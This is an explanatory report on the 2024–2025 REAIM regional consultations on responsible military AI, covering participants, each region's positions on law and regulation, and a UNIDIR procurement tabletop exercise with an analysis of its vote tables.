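# The REAIM regional consultations on responsible military AI, 2024–2025

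## Who met, where, and how the consultations worked

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series outside the United Nations, and companies, academics and civil society groups take part alongside government delegations. Each summit so far has produced a legally non-binding document that states may endorse: the Call to Action in The Hague (February 2023), the Blueprint for Action in Seoul (September 2024) and Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain (February 2026). The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that Nairobi will host the fourth summit in April 2027.

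Before the second and third REAIM summits, the organising governments held regional consultations, five in 2024 and five in 2025. At each one, officials from the region's states discussed military AI with one another and with invited experts. Most of what is publicly known about these meetings comes from two reports by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous, voluntarily funded institute in Geneva.

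### What the Hague summit left open

In *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, Vestner and François-Blouin of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy report that about 2,000 people attended the first summit and that 57 states agreed to its Call to Action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. They thought the summit had widened the debate. Until then, diplomats had concentrated on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action. States discuss these weapons at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. REAIM covers military uses of AI in general, such as predictive maintenance, training simulations and decision-support systems, which analyse data to help commanders make decisions, including on the use of force.

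The Call to Action urged governments to prioritize the responsible development and use of military AI and asked for further initiatives to that end. More detailed principles came only with the Blueprint in Seoul. It was unclear how many states would stay involved. Vestner and François-Blouin wondered how far China would engage. They had the same question about states that want a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, naming South Africa, Austria and the countries of Latin America and the Caribbean.

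According to Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, UNIDIR's report on the 2024 round, the Netherlands and South Korea used regional meetings to keep up the momentum of the first summit and to deepen their contacts beyond their usual partners. South Korea also planned to use the opinions it gathered to prepare for the Seoul summit. Several of the states in doubt sent officials, though attending did not commit them to anything. China sent officials to Singapore, South Africa to Nairobi, and Argentina, Brazil and Mexico to Santiago.

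### The two rounds

The Netherlands and South Korea convened all ten meetings, and Spain, as host of the third summit, joined them in 2025. The dates below come from Afina's 2024 report and its successor on the 2025 round, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, which UNIDIR published in February 2026.

| Date | Place | Region | Host or co-host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2024 | Singapore | Asia | Singapore |
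| 23 May 2024 | Istanbul | South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | Türkiye |
| 30 May 2024 | Online | Europe and North America | No regional co-host |
| 6 June 2024 | Nairobi | Africa | Kenya |
| 14 June 2024 | Santiago | Latin America and the Caribbean | Chile and Costa Rica |
| 20–21 May 2025 | Seoul | Asia-Pacific | South Korea |
| 5 June 2025 | Geneva and online | Europe and North America | France |
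| 17–18 June 2025 | Islamabad | West Asia and the Middle East | Pakistan |
| 27–28 August 2025 | Nairobi | Africa | Kenya |
| 8–9 December 2025 | New York and online | Latin America and the Caribbean | Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands |

Governments' own accounts of the consultations often include an extra day. For the four in-person meetings of 2024, this was the day before the consultation, when participants did a forecasting exercise. In 2025, it came afterwards, for a round table.

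The regional groupings changed between the two rounds, so comparing a region across the two years needs care. Pakistan joined the Asian group in Singapore in 2024, then hosted the group for West Asia and the Middle East in 2025. The 2024 Istanbul group, which combined South East Europe, the South Caucasus, the Middle East and Central Asia, had no direct successor in 2025. Latin America and the Caribbean had its own meeting in both years, but no state in the region hosted the 2025 one. Mexico attended with that group both times, while the United States and Canada joined the European group in 2025.

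The third summit was also delayed. When the Seoul consultation opened in May 2025, the organisers still planned to hold the summit on 11–12 September of that year, according to *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The summit took place on 4–5 February 2026, eight weeks after the Latin American and Caribbean meeting ended. Under the original schedule, that meeting would have come three months too late to influence the summit.

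### How a meeting ran

The in-person meetings in 2024 began with a forecasting exercise, which the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva ran for the participants and some additional observers. It was meant to give officials concrete situations to think about before they stated national positions. The exercise covered buying AI systems from abroad for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; military decision-making when tension is high and time is short; and how developers train decision-support systems for police on public databases and synthetic data. The online meeting for Europe and North America had no such exercise.

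On the following day states exchanged national views, with experts introducing the discussions. Six guiding questions, given here in shortened form, set the agenda:

1. What are the region's most important challenges in using military AI responsibly?
2. What helps or hinders cooperation, regionally and internationally?
3. How does the region see the application of international humanitarian law to military AI, and where does it find difficulty?
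4. How do states put responsible AI into practice, and which good practices can they share?
5. What should international discussions deal with first, and what stands in the region's way?
6. What should come next in the governance of military AI?

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians. The list leaves out international human rights law, which protects individuals in peace and war and also governs policing. That omission mattered most in Santiago, where the organisers had widened the subject to include law enforcement, border security and the fight against transnational organised crime. They did this to reflect the work of the region's armed and security forces, and kept the wider scope for the region's 2025 meeting.

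By the second round of consultations, the UN had also taken up military AI. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country led the adoption in 2024 of the first UN resolution on AI in the military domain. Such resolutions go through the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General was to collect states' views on military AI, with particular attention to matters other than lethal autonomous weapons. States at the 2025 REAIM consultations therefore had a second forum to consider, and the organisers asked them how the two should fit together.

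The first round of consultations had been about military AI, but a good part of the 2025 agenda was about REAIM itself. Officials first described national policies and practices. They then assessed REAIM so far and explained why their governments had or had not endorsed its 2023 and 2024 documents. Finally, they said what they wanted from the A Coruña summit and from REAIM in the longer run.

Participants in the 2024 round had recommended a tabletop exercise, and UNIDIR ran one at every 2025 meeting. Officials worked through a fictional scenario in which they bought an AI system, used it and responded when something went wrong. People from industry, universities, civil society and international organisations also took part. A one-day round table for these groups followed the consultations in Seoul, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, and state officials could attend. The one-day Geneva meeting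 had dedicated sessions for these groups instead.

### Who attended

The public record of attendance is patchy, and fullest for the Singapore consultation. *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) lists twelve countries that sent foreign affairs and defence officials: Vietnam, Thailand, the Philippines, Malaysia, Indonesia, China, India, Pakistan, Japan, Mongolia, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore, South Korea and the Netherlands bring the total to fifteen. Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, gave the same figure at the Seoul summit on 10 September 2024 and mentioned China, India and Singapore's fellow members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (*Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, 2024).

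*Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, from Kenya's Ministry of Defence, gives a total of 14 countries for the 2024 Nairobi consultation, but its list of African participants repeats several names. *Nairobi hosts first workshop on responsible use of AI in military* (Mwende, 2024) prints the list without the repeats and has 12 countries: Burundi, Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. The total would fit if the ministry counted the Netherlands and South Korea but not Kenya, though neither account explains it.

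All twelve countries returned in 2025. In *CS Defence Opens 2025 Africa Regional REAIM Consultations* (2025), Kenya's Ministry of Defence listed 17 African countries, now including Kenya, with Malawi, Sierra Leone, South Sudan and Zambia as newcomers. Africa is the only region with a list of participating countries for both rounds, so it is the only one where an outsider can confirm that largely the same states took part twice.

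Fourteen Latin American and Caribbean countries sent officials to Santiago. *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, a submission to the UN by Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists thirteen of them: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Trinidad and Tobago, and Uruguay. The fourteenth was Peru.

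No public list of participating states exists for Istanbul, for either of the meetings for Europe and North America, or for New York. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that about 40 officials from 12 countries attended the Seoul consultation, but did not name the countries. The Associated Press of Pakistan, in *Foreign Secretary emphasizes need for principle-guided AI development*, reported that 17 states from West, Central and South Asia attended the Islamabad consultation, also without naming them. CW Pakistan, in *Pakistan Hosts REAIM 2025 Consultations on Responsible Military AI Use* (2025), gives the same number and adds the Middle East to the regions represented. China and India both attended the Singapore consultation in 2024, but the Korean and Pakistani accounts do not show whether either took part in 2025, which is a significant gap given the size of their armed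 forces.

Afina names fourteen organisations whose experts attended in 2024, but does not present the list as complete. It includes international organisations such as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Organization of Turkic States, and research institutes such as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Universities and defence colleges from Türkiye and Kenya also sent people, as did the REAIM Global Commission, an expert body that the Netherlands set up after the first summit to help develop norms. The list includes no companies. Industry took part regularly only from 2025, in the tabletop exercises and round tables.

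A commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, RSIS (2025), called inclusiveness perhaps the most important feature of the first round. The school co-organised the Singapore meeting, so it was not neutral, but the African and Latin American lists give the claim some support.

### UNIDIR's role and its reports as evidence

UNIDIR was one of the expert bodies at the 2024 consultations. Its researcher Yasmin Afina attended all five meetings and wrote up what she heard, while the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue ran the exercises. In 2025 UNIDIR facilitated the consultations as "knowledge partner", designed the tabletop exercise and led the round tables. UNIDIR (2026) refers to its "design and delivery" of the 2025 meetings and says it had advised the successive host governments since well before 2023.

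Afina again attended every meeting and wrote the text for the second report, but this time she was describing a process that her own institute had helped to build. She credits sustained regional dialogue with a "catalytic effect" on national policies. Her evidence is that states reported new strategies and frameworks after the 2024 round, though many of them might have written these anyway.

The same person wrote both reports and heard all ten discussions, so a shift in emphasis between 2024 and 2025 is less likely to come from differences between rapporteurs. But she alone decided what counted as a common view and what as an exception, and there is no public transcript to check her choices against.

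Attribution is the greater difficulty, because Afina mostly assigns opinions to "a number of states" or "many states" of a region and seldom to a named government. This may have let officials speak more freely, but readers cannot tell whether three delegations or ten held a view, or whether the region's strongest military power shared it. Both reports also mix participants' views with UNIDIR's own reflections.

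The three countries that convened the consultations also helped pay for the reports on them. The Netherlands and South Korea were among the funders of the UNIDIR programme that produced the 2024 report. South Korea and Spain funded the 2026 study, and the Netherlands still supported the programme behind it. Microsoft was a programme funder in both years. Each report carries a note that its views are the author's alone, and the second includes states' complaints about REAIM, so the funding did not keep criticism out. It is still a reason for caution where the reports praise the process.

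A few points in the two reports can be checked against host governments' statements. Afina writes that a number of states in West Asia and the Middle East were deeply concerned about AI and nuclear weapons. Pakistan was probably one of them. The Associated Press of Pakistan reported that the country's foreign secretary, Amna Baloch, warned on the opening day in Islamabad that autonomous weapons had compressed decision time between nuclear-armed neighbours in South Asia. Most of the opinions in the reports cannot be matched to a state in this way, because governments released mostly the hosts' speeches from the meetings.

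## What each region argued for

Afina found that the regions broadly agreed on six points in the 2024 consultations. States saw military benefits in AI if armed forces use it responsibly, accepted that its use must comply with international law and ethical principles, and regarded human judgement and training as the basis of accountability. They also wanted to hear from companies, academics and civil society, to keep talking within their regions, and to build expertise where it is lacking.

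They did not agree on what "responsible" means, and governments with opposed policies could accept all six points. Each region's officials asked for different things, depending heavily on the threats their armed forces face. Readers can partly check Afina's summaries against the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), which contains replies from 31 states, all sent by April 2025, between the two rounds.

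### Asia-Pacific

Maritime security was central to what Asian states wanted from military AI in 2024. Governments hoped to use it to protect their sea borders, which are contentious in the region. They were also interested in autonomy because a communication link between an uncrewed vessel and its operator is difficult, and sometimes impossible, to establish on the high seas. A vessel with autonomous functions can keep operating there without instructions from shore.

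These conditions also made Asian states insist on acceptance tests, in which a buyer checks that a system works as required before putting it into service. They were thinking especially of off-the-shelf foreign systems, which might behave differently in local waters. At the Seoul summit, Ng described a similar priority in Singapore's policy. Since 2021, the country's principles for defence AI have covered appropriate testing and assurance, accountability for outcomes, designing systems from the start to withstand cyber and adversarial threats, and the risks of AI failure.

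Asian officials disagreed about prohibitions. Some wanted to ban certain uses, such as those with highly destructive capabilities, because of their humanitarian impact, while allowing AI meant only to "neutralise" an adversary. Others wanted to judge each case separately, because blanket bans would also rule out useful applications. The first position depends on what "neutralise" means, and Afina gives no definition that would distinguish jamming a radar station's signals from killing its crew.

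States also ranked the dangers differently. Some put misuse by malicious actors first, others harm to civilians, and others threats to nuclear and strategic stability. China came closest to the last group in its reply to the United Nations, which asked the major powers not to seek absolute military superiority through AI and warned of miscalculation and an arms race.

By the 2025 round, the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had adopted a joint statement on cooperation in defence AI. Experts and other non-government participants in Seoul said the Pacific Islands remained underrepresented in the discussion and the region's institutions were short of money for this work. Afina does not say whether the earlier disagreement over prohibitions had narrowed.

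### Africa

African states argued that any acceptable rule on military AI must take local context into account. Afina cites an estimate by the Geneva Academy, a research centre on the law of armed conflict, that Africa has more than 30 non-international armed conflicts. These are conflicts in which at least one side is a non-state armed group. Language barriers, ethnic tensions and competition for resources complicate them.

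*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) gives a general example of why context matters. In some cultures, it is normal for civilians to carry weapons, and an intelligence system trained on data from elsewhere may classify these people as threats.

African states wanted to consider the effects of military AI on trade and on economic and social rights, as well as on the battlefield. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gave officials a legal basis for this broader approach. Its Article 23(1) establishes a right to national and international peace and security, which Afina connects with the continent's post-colonial experience.

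They also considered a regional instrument perhaps even more important than a global one, because African states might agree among themselves on points that would not win global agreement. Global rules would be general, regional rules more specific, and national strategies the most detailed. Many governments were waiting for the African Union's Continental AI Strategy before finishing their own. The Union adopted it on 17 June 2024, eleven days after the Nairobi consultation.

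There was support for a common African position even though states disagreed about some risks. Some gave priority to the danger of AI in nuclear command systems, while others thought it less relevant to the continent. There is little independent evidence of how many African governments shared the regional approach, because Egypt was the only African state to reply to the United Nations in time for its report.

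In 2025, the spread of AI to non-state armed groups was a major concern for African states. Experts at the Nairobi round table wanted to identify the communities most vulnerable in conflict and to start from the harms those communities might suffer. Many countries had begun or completed national AI strategies, but at the regional level Afina mentions an African Union working group on AI that is potentially relevant to military uses, and no regional instrument on military AI.

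### Latin America and the Caribbean

For most Latin American and Caribbean governments, organised crime is a more pressing threat than war with another state, which is why the agenda in Santiago was wider. Smaller states saw AI as a way to make up for shortages of skilled staff, for example in surveillance and cyber defence. Costa Rica, which has no army, prioritised peaceful applications.

Because policing matters so much in the region, human rights law carried more weight there than in most other regions. Its states also emphasised the purpose of international humanitarian law, which is to limit the effects of war and protect civilians, while officials elsewhere were more inclined to ask what the law permits and how to comply with it. Many states in the region thought that AI would dehumanise war further.

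Afina distinguishes three approaches in the region. Some states, including Brazil, Chile and Mexico, focused on legal requirements and technical solutions. Others, including Costa Rica, prioritized the political process and creating norms. A third group, whose members she does not name, wanted regulation but feared that prohibitions would put their forces at a disadvantage against armed groups that already use AI.

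The national submissions suggest that these categories are loose, as Afina acknowledges. Chile's reply to the United Nations covers legal obligations and control measures, as her description would predict, but it also gives much space to dialogue, common understandings and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information to reduce mistrust. Argentina warns in its reply against general or premature regulation that would limit the independent development of legitimate defensive technology. This is close to the third group's conclusion, but for a different reason.

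Small Caribbean states sometimes agree to let larger powers help them fight crime on their territory. They complained that these powers often appear to use AI in the operations without explaining how, so the host state cannot hold them accountable. Afina suggests transparency standards for such operations. A government could make disclosure a condition of its consent, but a small state that needs the help is in a weak position to insist.

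In 2025, many states in the region wanted international discussions to focus mainly on risks, and several objected to listing greater lethality as an opportunity. They also stressed that much of their armed forces' work is unrelated to combat, such as building airports and responding to natural disasters.

### From South East Europe to West Asia

The states that met in Istanbul in 2024 were concerned mainly with land operations against armed groups, often in cluttered or inaccessible terrain. Drones are prominent in these conflicts, and Türkiye, Iran and China supply many of them, including models with autonomous functions. Officials wanted to know how to hold armed groups and technology companies accountable.

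When a system malfunctions, investigators may be unable to establish whether the fault lay in the design, the training data or the way soldiers used it, because the inner workings of many AI systems are opaque. Without that information, it is difficult to divide responsibility between the commander, the state and the manufacturer, and more difficult still if the supplier is foreign.

States in this group generally wanted some formal framework. They were open to a treaty, but also saw value in a code of conduct. One model was NATO's AI strategy, which includes shared principles for the alliance's members. Afina thought copying it would take tremendous effort, because the states in this region have no common alliance.

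In Islamabad in 2025, most state representatives from West Asia and the Middle East called for a human-centric approach. Participants in the round table stressed human control and judgement throughout a system's life, but had no settled definition of what this requires. In their replies to the United Nations, some states criticised phrases such as "meaningful human control" as too vague and said such wording could restrict legitimate research or military uses.

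The other subject was escalation to nuclear war. Participants worried about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. They also feared that AI could speed up a conventional conflict between nuclear-armed states until one of them resorted to nuclear weapons. South Asia was the main example, because its governments have little trust in one another. Experts added that an adversary could corrupt early-warning data before a crisis begins. They said AI should have no authority to make nuclear decisions, and wanted neutral places where the rival governments could talk.

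The change in membership, which brought in nuclear-armed Pakistan, probably explains the new emphasis better than a change of mind among the governments that met in Istanbul.

### Europe and North America

European and North American states disagreed in 2024 about whether military AI needs binding law. Supporters took inspiration from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, bans some uses and sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems. Opponents feared that overregulation would hold back innovation, and they rejected both a treaty and any document that might lead to one.

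Austria pointed out in its reply to the United Nations that the Act excludes systems developed for military, defence or national security purposes, but thought its risk-based method might still be useful, given the wide range of military applications. Governments would have to choose new criteria, since many military systems are meant to cause harm and a civilian scale would not distinguish lawful from unlawful harm.

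NATO gives its members common principles on AI without a treaty. These include traceability, which means people can reconstruct how a system was built and used, and explainability, which means they can understand its outputs. Several member states told the 2024 meeting that the alliance's strategy had influenced their own. Some also wanted a NATO regulator, with a supervisory board and expert advisers from universities and industry, to enforce legal and ethical requirements and carry out independent investigations. The regulator would strengthen oversight within the alliance but have no authority over states outside it.

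By 2025, the war in Ukraine had increased demand to develop and produce military AI quickly. Participants in the Geneva consultation nevertheless questioned the assumption that regulation slows innovation, and argued that good rules could encourage it. Afina attributes these views to participants in general, so the governments most opposed to regulation may not have softened their position.

### How three regions treat armed groups

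Officials in Nairobi, Istanbul and Santiago all worried about armed groups acquiring AI. But if an armed group bought commercial drones, added software that recognises vehicles, and used them to attack a police convoy, the officials would approach the attack through different bodies of law.

The Istanbul group would first ask whether the violence amounts to a non-international armed conflict. If the fighting is intense enough and the armed group is sufficiently organised, international humanitarian law applies and binds the armed group as well as the state. Below that threshold, human rights law and national law apply. Where humanitarian law applies, the main difficulty is enforcement, because investigators need political support, money and access to the area to collect evidence. States in the Istanbul group were especially unsure about "grey zone" operations, such as cyberattacks, that fall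 between peacetime and active conflict. They also wanted to consider compensation for civilian victims.

African states would give more attention to the African Charter, which also protects people during counter-terrorism operations in peacetime. If a government responded to an attack with AI surveillance of nearby villages, its duties to protect life and prevent discrimination would be relevant, as would the effects on local trade and livelihoods.

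In much of Latin America, the attack would probably be a matter for law enforcement. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the American Convention on Human Rights both protect the right to life, which prohibits the state from killing arbitrarily. In a 2019 opinion that Afina cites, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons, in war or peace, unless their use conforms with the right to life.

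Human rights law mainly binds governments, so the African and Latin American approaches offer more guidance on how the state may respond to the attack than on how to punish the group behind it. The Istanbul approach deals directly with the group, but achieves little if nobody can reach the scene or arrest those responsible. The approaches can work together as long as an international text on military AI covers both bodies of law.

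### What counts as the "military domain"

Countries also differ on whether the response to such an attack would be a military use of AI. Some assign the fight against organised crime to the armed forces, others to the police. The 2025 consultations produced further borderline cases, including naval patrols against illegal fishing and the army's use of ordinary office software.

Persi Paoli and colleagues propose sorting military activities into four categories:

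- **Armed conflict**, whether between states or involving non-state armed groups.
- **Other operations that require force**, such as counter-piracy, counter-terrorism and action against organised crime.
- **Support for national security**, including help for the police, border security and the protection of critical infrastructure.
- **Military assistance**, such as peacekeeping, disaster relief and search and rescue.

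The categories overlap, and an operation against a criminal group can become an armed conflict if the violence grows. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, also takes a broad view in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which lists counter-piracy, counter-terrorism and border security among military and security applications. Some participants in 2025 suggested following the International Criminal Court in looking at what an activity does instead of what a government calls it.

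Persi Paoli and colleagues argue that differences over scope need not obstruct international governance. This is convincing for discussions, where a broad agenda gives countries such as Costa Rica a reason to take part. Binding rules would need a more firmly defined scope, because a government could otherwise avoid them by transferring a surveillance system from the army to the police.

### Where the regions remained furthest apart

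States within several regions disagreed about a new treaty. Some wanted a treaty covering all military AI. Others wanted to deal first with lethal autonomous weapon systems, which had been discussed for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and some thought existing law was enough. Supporters of new rules on these weapons also disagreed about where to put those rules. An additional protocol to the Convention would build on the existing talks, but critics pointed out that many states do not belong to the Convention.

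The United Nations summary of national views confirms this division. Some states preferred a legally binding framework, while others saw no current need for new legal measures. A possible compromise was to agree on norms first and turn them into legal commitments later.

The same summary also records that several states opposed the concept itself of norms, rules and principles of responsible development and use, on the grounds that it lacked consensus. By contrast, Afina reports that every state at the 2024 consultations agreed on the importance of responsible development and use. The organisers chose whom to invite, so the consultations may have made international agreement look wider than it was.

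Much of the dispute is about whether existing law leaves gaps. The General Assembly has affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. In his conclusions to the UN report, the Secretary-General called this an important baseline but said important questions about how the law applies remain unresolved. States that consider current law sufficient can try to answer those questions through national policy and legal reviews of new weapons, while supporters of a treaty want common answers that bind every party.

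States disagreed about the role of industry, both within and between regions. In 2024, some governments held that only states should negotiate and adopt rules, while companies, universities and civil society should help carry them out. Others wanted industry and civil society to contribute within the formal process. Some states discussed international cybersecurity talks as a model, in which company representatives can share technical expertise but governments make the decisions.

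Both sides had practical reasons to involve companies. Developers make many of the choices that determine whether a system can comply with the law, but they may know little about their customers' legal obligations. Some states in Asia and Latin America noted that developers who support a war effort might count as taking a direct part in hostilities, which would allow an enemy to attack them lawfully.

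By 2025, participants in every region described companies' influence on military AI as decisive. Most of the states consulted expected to buy systems from abroad, so they needed information from suppliers about training data, testing and maintenance. The question of who should make the rules remained open. Participants from West Asia and the Middle East insisted that states were the primary actors, partly because government agencies do much of the region's research. Chile had told the UN that industry, academia and civil society were essential to the discussion, but many governments wanted to keep the final decisions for themselves.

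## What participants would demand when buying military AI

States that buy military AI instead of building it have the most influence over a supplier before they sign the contract. Argüello (2026), in a policy brief for the NPSGlobal Foundation, argues that the urgent task for most governments is to buy and run these systems without becoming dependent on the seller. UNIDIR's 2025 tabletop exercise put participants in the position of buyers, and their votes are the only quantitative evidence from the consultations.

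### Three systems in two months

Participants played state officials in a fictional conflict that was getting worse. They had two months to buy three AI systems:

- **Electronic warfare equipment** to disrupt the enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals.
- **A surveillance swarm** of stealthy uncrewed vehicles that navigate autonomously, to track the enemy's smuggling. These were vessels in the Asia-Pacific exercise and aircraft in the other four.
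- **A decision-support system** to upgrade existing battle-management software.

UNIDIR chose the two-month deadline to reflect a worldwide trend towards faster purchases, but it is short even by that standard. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes a United States programme that aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and British rules that allow up to three years for digital projects. The closest real case is wartime Ukraine, where military units buy directly from an online marketplace. The votes therefore show what participants would insist on in an emergency, and they might choose differently with more time.

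UNIDIR drew up ten assurance measures, which are checks or contract terms that give a buyer confidence in a system:

1. **Legal reviews:** the contract requires regular checks that the system complies with international law.
2. **Performance reviews:** the contract requires regular checks of precision, usefulness and consistency.
3. **Third-party review:** an outside organisation regularly audits the system.
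4. **Maintenance:** the supplier hands all maintenance to the buyer, including troubleshooting and retraining the AI.
5. **Decommissioning:** the buyer takes full control of retiring the system, including disposal and deletion of data.
6. **Pre-deployment information:** the buyer sees the training data, test methods and laboratory history.
7. **Digital forensics:** the parties set up technical means to investigate incidents and agree who is responsible for what.
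8. **Reliability:** the supplier must keep the system reliable throughout its life.
9. **Disclosure:** the supplier must report vulnerabilities it discovers after the sale.
10. **Supplier backdoor:** the supplier keeps access to systems in use, to look for new vulnerabilities.

Participants discussed the measures in groups, and then each person voted for three per system. The published figures combine the votes of officials and other participants, so some of the votes on suppliers' duties may have come from suppliers.

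### How the votes fell

The table gives each measure's percentage of a region's votes, in the order electronic warfare / swarm / decision support. If votes were spread evenly, every measure would get 10%. Each person chose three measures, so a measure that everybody chose would get 33.3%.

| Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and the Caribbean | West Asia and the Middle East |
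|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | 13.3 / 9.8 / 17.1 | 14.7 / 6.5 / 17.9 | 23.3 / 15.6 / 16.1 | 12.5 / 25 / 18.5 | 3 / 10.6 / 17.6 |
| Performance reviews | 12.6 / 16.7 / 10.9 | 18.9 / 18.5 / 12.6 | 13.3 / 15.6 / 16.1 | 20.8 / 16.7 / 14.8 | 15.2 / 16.7 / 8.8 |
| Third-party review | 2.2 / 4.5 / 2.3 | 0 / 0 / 1.1 | 13.3 / 3.1 / 16.1 | 8.3 / 0 / 11.1 | 1.5 / 0 / 4.4 |
| Maintenance | 17 / 15.2 / 14.7 | 5.3 / 8.7 / 4.2 | 3.3 / 3.1 / 3.2 | 8.3 / 16.7 / 0 | 13.6 / 12.1 / 14.7 |
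| Decommissioning | 2.2 / 3 / 2.3 | 1.1 / 6.5 / 0 | 0 / 6.2 / 0 | 0 / 4.2 / 3.7 | 1.5 / 4.5 / 4.4 |
| Pre-deployment information | 20.7 / 15.2 / 17.1 | 15.8 / 17.4 / 14.7 | 6.7 / 9.4 / 3.2 | 0 / 12.5 / 14.8 | 18.2 / 18.2 / 13.2 |
| Digital forensics | 3.7 / 6.1 / 7 | 8.4 / 6.5 / 10.5 | 13.3 / 9.4 / 19.4 | 8.3 / 8.3 / 14.8 | 18.2 / 6.1 / 14.7 |
| Reliability | 15.6 / 22.7 / 20.9 | 18.9 / 23.9 / 18.9 | 13.3 / 18.8 / 16.1 | 29.2 / 12.5 / 7.4 | 16.7 / 22.7 / 7.4 |
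| Disclosure | 11.1 / 5.3 / 6.2 | 14.7 / 9.8 / 20 | 13.3 / 15.6 / 3.2 | 12.5 / 4.2 / 14.8 | 10.6 / 4.5 / 13.2 |
| Supplier backdoor | 1.5 / 1.5 / 1.6 | 2.1 / 2.2 / 0 | 0 / 3.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.5 / 4.5 / 1.5 |

The regions agreed most clearly on legal reviews of the decision-support system, which drew between 16.1% and 18.5% of the votes in every region. About half the voters in each region therefore put legal reviews among their three choices. Participants told Afina that such software could affect how commanders apply humanitarian law, with direct consequences for civilians. For electronic warfare, the share of votes for legal reviews ranged from 3% in West Asia and the Middle East to 23.3% in Europe and North America.

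Existing law may not require the review that participants most agreed on. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would violate international law. As Goussac and Boulanin point out, the Protocol defines none of these terms, so it is unclear when an updated system counts as "new", and some military AI may not count as a weapon, means or method at all. Software that advises a commander is especially likely to fall outside the requirement, but a contract clause could still require a review.

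The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), by a lawyer at a defence technology company, says the clause should oblige the manufacturer to cooperate with further reviews and make requested changes, because updates and retraining can change a system substantially after the first review. Without such terms, a government could find a legal problem and have no right to make the manufacturer fix it.

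Third-party review, decommissioning and a supplier backdoor drew little support overall. Support never exceeded 4.5% for a backdoor or 6.5% for decommissioning. Third-party review did better in two regions, reaching 16.1% in Europe and North America and 11.1% in Latin America and the Caribbean for decision support.

### How many people voted

Afina gives percentages but not the number of voters, which can be estimated from them. In the Latin American and Caribbean column for electronic warfare, the smallest total that reproduces every figure is 24 votes. With that total, reliability would have 7 votes (29.2%), performance reviews 5 (20.8%), legal reviews and disclosure 3 each (12.5%), and third-party review, maintenance and forensics 2 each (8.3%). These add up to 24, which would be eight people at three votes each.

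The same method gives these totals for electronic warfare:

| Region | Smallest vote total that fits | Approximate voters |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 135 | 45 |
| Asia-Pacific | 95 | 32 |
| West Asia and the Middle East | 66 | 22 |
| Europe and North America | 30 | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | 8 |

These numbers are inferred from the published figures. Twice as many people could have produced the same percentages only if every measure in the column had received an even number of votes, which is unlikely. The African estimate of 45 voters is also plausible, since it averages fewer than three for each of the 17 countries on the list from Kenya's Ministry of Defence, even before counting participants from outside government.

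With eight voters, one person's choice moves a measure by more than four percentage points, compared with less than one in Africa. Afina warns that the results indicate priorities expressed at the meetings, not regional positions. In the two smallest groups, those priorities reflect the preferences of only a small number of people.

The decision-support column for Europe and North America also has an error: it adds up to only 93.4%. Its other figures fit a total of 31 votes, so about two votes are missing. If both were for disclosure, its share would rise from 3.2% to 9.7%, and the region's participants would no longer appear almost indifferent to it.

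### Which contrasts hold up

Afina connects the regional differences to how each region obtains its technology. In West Asia and the Middle East, participants wanted full control of maintenance and gave almost no votes to outside reviewers. Some linked this to the government's large role in research and said the state should keep authority over its data, especially where systems operate near sensitive borders. Participants in Europe and North America showed the opposite pattern, which Afina suggests may reflect a culture of partnership between governments and companies.

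The figures for other regions weaken this explanation. For all three systems, African participants gave maintenance at least as large a share of their votes as participants from West Asia and the Middle East did, and Afina does not describe African research as concentrated in government. A wish to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers would explain both regions better. Asia-Pacific participants were even less interested in third-party review than those from West Asia and the Middle East, yet they did not insist on controlling maintenance. European and North American participants, who were more open to outside reviewers, cast about four votes for them on electronic warfare, one on the swarm and five on decision support.

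The regional difference over legal reviews of electronic warfare equipment is harder to dismiss. On the inferred numbers, about seven of ten voters in Europe and North America chose the measure, compared with two of 22 in West Asia and the Middle East. One or two changed votes would not close that gap, though a different choice of delegates might.

Afina also compares the three systems, but the data only partly support her comparison. She writes that pre-deployment information, maintenance and reliability received a substantial share of the electronic-warfare votes in every region. In Europe and North America, they received 23.3% combined, less than the 30% they would have received if votes were spread evenly across all the measures. In Latin America and the Caribbean, nobody voted for pre-deployment information.

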